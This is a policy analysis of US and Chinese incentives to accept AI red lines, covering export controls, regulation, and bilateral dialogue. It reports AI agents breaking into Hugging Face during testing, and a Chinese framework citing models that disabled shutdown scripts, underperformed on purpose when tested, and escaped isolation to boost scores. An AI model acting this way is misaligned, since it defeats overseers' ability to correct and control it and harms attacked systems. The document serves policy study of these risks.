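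If officials believe this, the loss they expect from restraint depends on how far ahead they think the US is. In April, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported, while Trump told CBS in November that China was a year behind. If American developers stopped for four months while Chinese developers carried on at their usual pace, the US would go from three months ahead to one month behind on Bessent's lower figure. On Trump's figure it would still be eight months ahead, which makes a pause look acceptable, but he has not drawn that conclusion. He may not believe the number, or he may see too little danger to justify giving up any of the lead.

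Bessent also told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, and that America's best defence is to keep its own laboratories ahead, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. The first claim is false, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The second is more reasonable, because a defender with the better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them. The Treasury has been working with the 11 largest American banks to repair such weaknesses, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

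This makes the Beijing line on cyberattacks particularly unattractive to Washington. In April Bessent praised Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead. A strict limit on hacking ability might have prohibited that model. The US would give up much less under the line on weapons of mass destruction, because it has already renounced biological and chemical weapons.

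### The money that depends on AI

Bessent expects AI to become the main source of American economic growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4% of the economy. His figure exaggerates AI's contribution because it includes other kinds of computing and does not subtract imported equipment. Still, a government facing voters would be reluctant to slow such an important industry.

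According to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026), Trump told *Time* magazine in late September, "We're making a lot of money with that industry." He warned that regulation could put American technology companies out of business. Investors share some of this worry. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for slower AI development, share prices slipped the next trading morning, partly because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and construction materials.

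However, the investors were reacting to a possible general slowdown, which the Beijing red lines do not require. A rule against models helping to make nerve agents would have little effect on spending on data centres. A limit on self-improvement could be much more expensive, because AI companies increasingly rely on their models to build the next ones.

### What Washington has done to American companies

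The clearest case of restraint is the June directive on foreign users, after which Anthropic switched off two models even for Americans. This showed that the US government could get an American company to withdraw its best products in the United States without a treaty or a new law. Trump later boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

The directive is only limited evidence that the government puts safety first, for two reasons. It concerned who could use the models, not what they could do, so the motive could as easily have been to keep advanced AI away from foreigners as to make it safe. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration, and the Pentagon had tried to label its models a security risk. The evidence would be stronger if the government treated a company it liked the same way.

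Trump's June executive order on AI oversight is weaker evidence. He revoked Joe Biden's order when he returned to office and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, which suggests oversight was not a priority. He could also revoke his own order as easily as he revoked Biden's, so a foreign government would be unwise to treat it as a lasting promise.

The government gave up even less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that companies should have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?*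 (2026) concludes that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The auditors might still learn things about AI companies that regulators would later need to know.

Trump prefers to rely on the Justice Department, which he described to *Time* as his guardrail. He told CBS that officials had once called the head of a large AI company who was "doing something bad with AI" and told him to get ready for jail, and that the man then changed everything. Trump did not name him, and the story has not been publicly confirmed. Even if the story is true, such threats would do little to enforce red lines, because prosecutors need a crime and building a model that can copy itself is not obviously one. The Chinese government also cannot check what an American official said in such a call, so the call gives it no reason to restrain its own companies.

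The Treasury's plan for exchanging warnings with China is more promising. Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sending a useful warning has a real drawback, because it may reveal an embarrassing failure or an unrepaired weakness to a rival. But a warning comes after something has gone wrong, and a government can send it without forbidding anything.

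Bessent treats even this cooperation as a benefit of the US lead in AI. He said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He wanted to establish American "best practices" and values first, then spread them to the rest of the world.

### Export controls

The US government has given up the most for its export controls, the rules on which AI chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the main controls in October 2022 and said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described further rules from December 2024 as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI.

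According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send the chips to any company based in China or certain other countries, wherever the company planned to use them. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Bessent said it would make no sense to ban the sale of chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad.

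BIS therefore issued a rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China, or another country on the list, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

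989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work, and it covers customers who rent through an intermediary and chips installed before the rule existed. A foreign operator must get permission to start selling that much computing power to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that already has such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face limits on future exports to it. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*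 (2026).

The rule may reduce American chipmakers' sales, and it requires data centres in friendly countries to investigate who owns their customers. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain relations with Beijing just after the summit.

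These export controls limit who can use the chips, but not what they may build. A supplier needs a licence to rent a Chinese company more than 750 H100s, even if the customer wants to train a harmless model. Running 750 H100s for 90 days at 40% of full speed would provide about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. An American company at home can use a hundred times as many chips to train a dangerous model without an export licence.

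BIS also gave up a control on the models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the new BIS rule that replaces it removes the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A government worried mainly about the spread of dangerous systems would have had good reason to keep that control.

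Washington has also traded away export controls. After trade talks with China in November 2025, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year, which had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). This willingness to trade controls could help a negotiator persuade China to accept red lines. It also suggests that the US government considers at least some of these restrictions negotiable, which a true red line cannot be.

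Someone who wants red lines could still defend the controls. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would make a pause less frightening, and the customer checks would help governments identify who is running very large training jobs. So far, though, Washington has used its lead as a reason not to pause.

### Ranking the evidence by cost

The table lists the most expensive actions first. The order of the top two is debatable, because Anthropic bore most of the cost of the June directive.

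| Action or statement | Main cost | What it suggests about Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on overseas data centres | Lost chip sales, burdens on friendly countries, tension with China | It wants to stay ahead of China |
| Directive on foreign access to two Anthropic models | 18 days without two leading American products | It will restrict a model it sees as a security threat |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | A reopened loophole for blacklisted companies | It will trade some controls for economic gains |
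| Incident warnings | Possible exposure of weaknesses to a rival | It wants to avoid accidents and misunderstandings |
| June executive order | Little, since a president can revoke it | It accepts some federal role in AI oversight |
| White House Accord | Little, since companies do the work and can ignore it | It prefers companies to police themselves |
| Remarks for and against guardrails | Almost nothing | Very little |

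The two costliest actions deny foreigners something. None of the seven actions required the government to give up an ability it wanted for itself, but several of the Beijing red lines might.

### Voters, Congress and divisions in the administration

American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". About 80% said it should, and only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The poll came before this year's hacking incidents, which have probably not made people less cautious. But the only drawback of safety rules mentioned in the question was slower development, and some respondents might have answered differently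 if it had also mentioned losing to China.

Public opinion matters more to a government when it decides elections, but there is little sign that opinion on AI decided the one on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trump blamed the war in Iran, petrol prices, dislike of Israel, weak candidates and bad messaging, and did not mention AI. However, he has an interest in what he blames, and AI had become a political liability before the vote. According to The Korea Times, many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education. Politicians can respond to those worries without accepting any red lines. Trump, for example, says he is making data centres supply their own electricity.

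The new Congress will have more influence over budgets and can call hearings and issue subpoenas, so it could force companies and officials to disclose accidents they would rather keep quiet. Passing binding limits will be harder, since Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. One model for such a law is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would stop companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

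Congress is also keen to beat China. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has called America the "superhero" of the AI contest and China the "supervillain". Holland & Knight report growing concern in both parties about chip exports and remote access. In 2025 the Senate voted to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, though Congress dropped the requirement from the final defence bill. The midterms may therefore bring more scrutiny of American companies and tougher controls on Chinese ones.

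Administration officials disagree about which companies to trust and which department decides, but none of those involved has publicly questioned the aim of staying ahead. Bessent praised Anthropic's model while the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In May he said he knew nothing about approvals to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. By November the Treasury had more say, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its data centre rule. That put the department preparing AI talks with China in charge of new restrictions on Chinese companies.

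### What would make restraint worthwhile

Restraint would serve Washington's interest if the harm it prevented were greater than what it cost. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a red line lowers the chance of a disaster, *D* the damage that the disaster would do to the US, *E* the economic cost of the line, and *R* the cost of losing ground to China. The line is worth having when

Δ*p* × *D* > *E* + *R*.

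Suppose a red line lowered the annual chance of a two-trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. It would be worth 20 billion dollars a year, which could easily justify testing whether models help people make bioweapons, but not giving up the US lead in AI if officials are right about how much that lead is worth.

A serious accident involving an American model could change the left side of this comparison by persuading officials that the danger is larger than they thought. The breaches so far have not persuaded Trump, who called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Narrower red lines would reduce *E*. *R* is the greatest obstacle, but it would shrink a great deal if China accepted the same limits and Washington could verify that it kept them. Trump's condition was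 that guardrails not put America behind, and a limit that bound both countries equally would meet it.

Trump's attack on "globalist" regulation leaves some room for a deal between two governments. On the day of his speech, the Chinese foreign ministry said he had called for cooperation on super intelligence, though it described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. He would find a bilateral agreement with few prohibitions and reliable checks much easier to accept than a treaty run by a UN agency.

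### What public statements cannot reveal

Trump's public statements don't establish how much he wants limits. He may want them more than he admits. A negotiator who seems eager for a deal usually has to concede more, so he could have scorned regulation in Shenzhen to get better terms. He may also want them less than he told CBS, since he gave that interview three days after a heavy defeat, when he was promising to work with the winners.

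The views of the military and the intelligence agencies are even harder to discover. They would know best how much an autonomous hacking system is worth to the US, and they have good reason to keep their estimate secret. If they value it highly, the US government could sign a red line on cyberattacks and quietly exempt its own laboratories. Even a president who wanted restraint could promise it only until January 2029, when the current term ends.

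Some future actions would show more about the US government's willingness to accept restraint than anything officials have said. The government could delay a model from a company it favours, or give the accord's auditors legal powers. It could also offer China chip licences in exchange for inspections, or open an American laboratory to the same inspectors.

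## What the Chinese government gains and loses by restraint

The Chinese government regulates its AI companies more strictly than Washington does, but its binding rules mostly cover what they offer to the Chinese public. Officials have published detailed warnings about AI systems that escape, deceive their testers or improve themselves, but none of the main published rules forbids companies to build them. China is close behind the United States in AI, which gives its government a reason to refuse a freeze on development. But the government could gain from red lines that American companies would reach first.

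### What Beijing says abroad

In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control. In 2024 he agreed with Joe Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025, one of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

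The government was less receptive to Anthropic's Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later he said that AI's speed made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

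These statements are more consistent than they seem, because Amodei had not proposed equal restraint. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a firm that advises businesses on Chinese policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Beijing's refusal in September is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an offer that treated both countries alike. Trump rejected a slowdown too,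 so Beijing did not have to consider one.

China prefers to discuss AI in bodies where it has more influence. The Global AI Governance Action Plan it published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 asks for shared risk testing and information about threats, but mostly concerns development, infrastructure and wider access to AI. At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. When Xi promoted the organisation that autumn, its timetable, leadership and structure were still unclear, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

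Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's cyberspace regulator would keep its own system at home while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad. If that happens, China could gain a large role in making global rules without changing what its companies may build.

### The official list of risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best official account of what worries Chinese experts. Its publisher is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September, the same day as the "fear-mongering" remark. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that research institutes and companies helped draft this version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration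 of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The warnings in TC260's AI safety framework have become less hypothetical with each edition. The 2024 version said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and sought power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The Chinese text of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reported incidents in which models disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The 2026 version also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its development might escape human control.

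Together, the three editions discuss the subjects of at least four of the five Beijing red lines, but treat them as risks to manage. Their opening principles make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). On catastrophic risks, the editions promise only to study guidelines that everyone could agree on.

The framework is also only guidance. It recommends that developers check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to keep monitoring them, as technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still had gaps that urgently needed filling, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The admission is believable because state media have little reason to exaggerate a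 regulator's shortcomings.

### What companies must do at home

China's binding rules have forced companies to delay products. In 2023 Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, even though ChatGPT was already available elsewhere. Companies may now need a security assessment and an official filing before they launch a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can also inspect the service's training data and algorithms.

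Further rules took effect in July 2026, covering AI services that imitate human personalities. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some custom agents before the deadline, according to *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, 2026). Beijing is clearly willing to make large companies withdraw popular products. That is better evidence of restraint than anything its diplomats have said, but the restraint concerns how AI affects users and public opinion.

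The Communist Party has its own reason to favour restraint, because it tolerates no rival centre of power and an AI system that officials could not direct might become one. This motive may be more dependable than concern for humanity, because it would survive a change of foreign policy. But the same desire for control may also lead the Party to want powerful AI for its police and armed forces, and to trust itself with systems it would not let anyone else have.

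The rules' main weakness is that they apply only to publicly released AI. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company could therefore build a model that copies itself and test it privately without breaking those measures. The American breaches also happened during testing, when this exemption matters most.

China may soon have a rule that comes closer to a red line. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision, according to Outlook India. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the world's first, says Brian Tse, who heads Concordia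 AI. If the final text applies to testing inside companies, it will show that Beijing is prepared to restrict more than public products.

### Growth and open models

The government has also told almost every industry to use more AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The state also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) that year. A general slowdown in AI would put these plans at risk. Narrow red lines would threaten them much less, because a factory can use AI to inspect parts without a system that can replicate itself or hack a bank.

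Beijing's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to reconcile with red lines. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) notes that Xi attended China's main AI conference for the first time in July 2026. In his speech there, he reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Open models win users and influence for China. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now use a Chinese model as their base.

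The framework acknowledges the danger that safeguards can be removed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that the government already has the power to limit open releases, so the fact that it hasn't suggests officials don't consider the danger serious enough. They may also believe that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to investigate the July attack because the more restricted American models were less useful.

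### The export proposal of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at hacking, including escaping from test environments and replicating itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Developers would need a licence to export a model if it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), took 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

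This draft names two abilities that worry advocates of red lines, and it would be binding. But it would let Chinese companies build and keep systems with those abilities, just as American chip controls do not restrict American developers. Export licensing also would not stop a system that could copy itself across the internet from spreading outside China.

Other parts of the draft have little to do with safety. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the draft is mainly a tool of control and leverage, because it covers chip designs and large computing clusters that carry no risk of misuse. Foreigners could also keep using the same powerful models as an online service, which would leave them dependent on the Chinese provider. Open-source exports would get automatic licences.

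The proposal could still be useful to negotiators. Exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, which gives officials better records of where advanced models go. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in California's AI safety law and in Biden's former executive order. The commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice when drafting the rules. Two governments that already use the same threshold would have one less point to negotiate.

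### How being slightly behind changes the calculation

China is further behind in computing power than the performance of its best models might suggest. Its largest known training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. Colville puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10²⁶, or five times as much. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index in September, in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other leading open models, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

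Index points do not convert exactly into months. But American estimates of the gap range from Bessent's three months to Trump's year, and China could hope to close a gap of either size. Chinese developers also made significant progress in the summer of 2026. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese industry has learned to work around shortages of computing power by adapting its hardware, models and data.

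Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and so has little reason to accept limits. He calls its willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety "low". If, for example, Beijing thought it had a 40% chance of overtaking the United States, a permanent freeze would take away that chance, whereas a country with a 2% chance would give up little by accepting one.

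Beijing appears to fear such a freeze. The research firm Omdia believes Chinese officials see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*.

McGuire's argument implies that a wider US lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but Washington would then have more to lose by stopping. Chinese officials would also have good reason to suspect that the agreement was meant to keep them behind.

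The opposing argument is that the country that is behind gains most from a mutual pause. If the race has a winner and China expects to lose, a mutual pause is better for China than finishing second. A pause would also give China time to improve its chips, unless the agreement covered chip factories.

Much depends on what kind of limit the two governments choose. A freeze stops each country where it is, so American developers would keep their fivefold advantage in training compute. A ceiling stops everyone at the same level. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ operations, American developers would have to stop there while Chinese developers caught up. Were the largest Chinese training runs to double in size every six months, they would reach it in

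6 × log₂ 5 ≈ 14 months.

In the earlier comparison for Washington, *R* was the harm from losing ground to the other country. China would gain ground under a ceiling, so *R* would be negative for Beijing, which might benefit from the ceiling even if its officials thought a disaster unlikely.

China benefits from a pause only if the United States also obeys it. If American laboratories secretly continued, China would have given up its chance to catch up and received nothing. Chinese developers could also lose a cheap source of progress, because a pause would leave them fewer new models to learn from. American agencies accuse them of distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of Claude and GPT. The Chinese commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless and says that many companies use distillation.

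Most red lines are closer to a limit on what any country may build than to a freeze at current levels, which weakens the objection that they would lock in an American lead. A ban on AI that improves itself without human help would probably restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first, since they have reported how far they have automated their own research. It would also obstruct Zhipu's plan for a self-training model, so China would lose something too. No country is known to have a system that can replicate itself outside a test environment, so a ban on such systems would leave the current ranking largely unchanged.

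The cyber red line is more difficult because American models may have already crossed it. An agreement that let existing models stay in use would leave China at a permanent disadvantage. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has written that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. China would therefore gain a great deal if an agreement required existing models to be withdrawn, but Washington would be much less likely to accept those terms.

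### Two readings of Chinese diplomacy

The generous reading is that Chinese officials talk about loss of control because they fear it. TC260 has discussed the subject in every edition of its framework, in technical detail that Chinese developers could use. The government has also begun turning some of those concerns into rules for AI agents.

On a suspicious reading, Beijing wants influence over global rules and relief from American export controls. The framework gives this reading some support. It lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, so a Chinese negotiator could argue that chip controls belong in any discussion of AI safety. The framework also calls for the World AI Cooperation Organization to play a full part in international governance, which would help China whether or not it made AI safer.

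Melanie Hart, a China specialist, told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that Beijing had used AI talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats with no technical expertise in AI. She suggested judging future talks by whether Chinese technical experts attend. This is a sensible test, but a government that wanted American secrets would also have reason to send experts, because they would understand those secrets better than diplomats would.

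A government can have both motives, and either one would lead it to make much the same speeches. The table lists some behaviour that would help outsiders tell which motive matters more.

| Question | Sincere concern would suggest | A bid for influence or chips would suggest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a safety deal depend on chips? | Beijing accepts useful limits without relief from export controls | Beijing refuses unless Washington sells more chips | Unclear, though the framework calls export controls a safety risk |
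| What happens to risky open models? | Regulators block their release, at home and abroad | Releases continue while they win users | The October draft offers open-source exports automatic licences |
| Do the rules reach inside laboratories? | Developers must pass independent tests during training | Binding rules stay focused on public services | Only guidance covers safety checks during training |
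| What follows a serious accident? | Beijing warns other governments quickly | Officials hide it to protect China's reputation | No public case has tested this |

The evidence on open models and laboratories currently favours the suspicious reading, though it fits a worried and undecided government almost as well. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk interview with the China specialists Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan, one of the two said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The most persuasive new evidence would be a limit that made Chinese companies lose foreign users and brought Beijing nothing in return.

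### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders do not know how China's leaders weigh these interests, what Xi's advisers tell him about the chance of catching up, or whether he believes the race has an end point. According to Transpacifica, Reuters relied on three unnamed people for its report that the commerce ministry had discussed limits on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials could already have given companies private instructions that are stricter or weaker than the published rules.

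Chinese agencies may also want different things. The CAC drafts rules for companies, the commerce ministry guards valuable technology, and the Ministry of State Security worries about foreign attacks. A foreign government that hears one of them call for safety cannot assume the others agree, or that any of them speaks for the armed forces. China's published AI rules reveal very little about what its military laboratories are building.

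Accidents are perhaps the most important unknown. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider its support for open models. She expects, based on its handling of Covid-19, that it would clamp down before sharing what happened. China might then become much more cautious about AI without other governments learning why or being able to check how far the caution went.

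## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI risks, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026 the Trump administration said the two presidents also wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Both governments therefore support some limits on AI, but these limits apply only to how armed forces use it, not to what companies may build. Neither government has announced a way to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the limits.

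### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment matches one of the red-lines campaign's examples.

The commitment still leaves AI a large role in nuclear forces. Officers could use it to analyse satellite images, judge whether missiles are incoming and recommend a response. If a system wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to react, a human would make the decision, but would base it mostly on the system's report.

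Nobody has publicly accused either government of breaking the promise, but that is weak evidence that such promises work. Launch procedures are secret, so outsiders would probably not notice a breach. Leaders also have little wish to let a machine control their most dangerous weapons, so they have little reason to break the promise. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

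### The AI dialogue

The two governments have started an official AI dialogue twice. Biden and Xi agreed on the first in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead a delegation to AI talks in September, which would be the first official ones under Trump (Quartz, 2026).

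At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue on AI. Bessent disclosed this first, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments' written accounts of the summit used the phrase "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations found that Washington presented it as a set of business deals and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship. The two governments could also agree on "human control" of AI and mean different things by it.

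The September summit in Washington produced the first written commitments on AI under Trump. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh of eight. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American version is almost the same. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. These differences hardly matter, because the shared text requires so little. Its promise to exchange views is compatible with both leaders' stated positions.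 According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said at the White House that AI must always be under human control.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to bdnews24 (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange testing methods, but the September texts did not promise this, so it is best read as what Washington hoped for. He also warned Americans to "harbour no illusions" about their differences with China.

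The promised November round took place if it meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, as The Korea Times interpreted it. That meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety but does not mention a separate session for officials, so it is unclear whether technical specialists met. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic goal for the round was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

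### What the incident channel needs

The channel could be the most useful of these commitments, but the governments announced it before explaining how it would work. According to InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. The news site Arab48 pointed out that the White House also did not name the agencies that would run the channel. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

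Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Otherwise, a government could not warn the other about incidents it had not heard of. The attack on Hugging Face shows that even a strict reporting law might not be enough. According to OpenAI's August report, its agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week. The law would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents.

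The governments would also have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. A low threshold, such as any unauthorised access, might produce so many alerts that officials stop taking them seriously, and each alert could expose a weakness. With a high threshold, such as a hospital shutting down, the victim would usually know about the attack already. The other government could still help by explaining that nobody had ordered the attack. Without that explanation, Chinese officials who found hundreds of American AI agents in a government network could reasonably suspect the CIA.

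Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that ordered an attack will not report it. The channel could still help with attacks by criminals or terrorists, whom both governments want to stop. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the channel needs both a routine process and a fast way to alert them.

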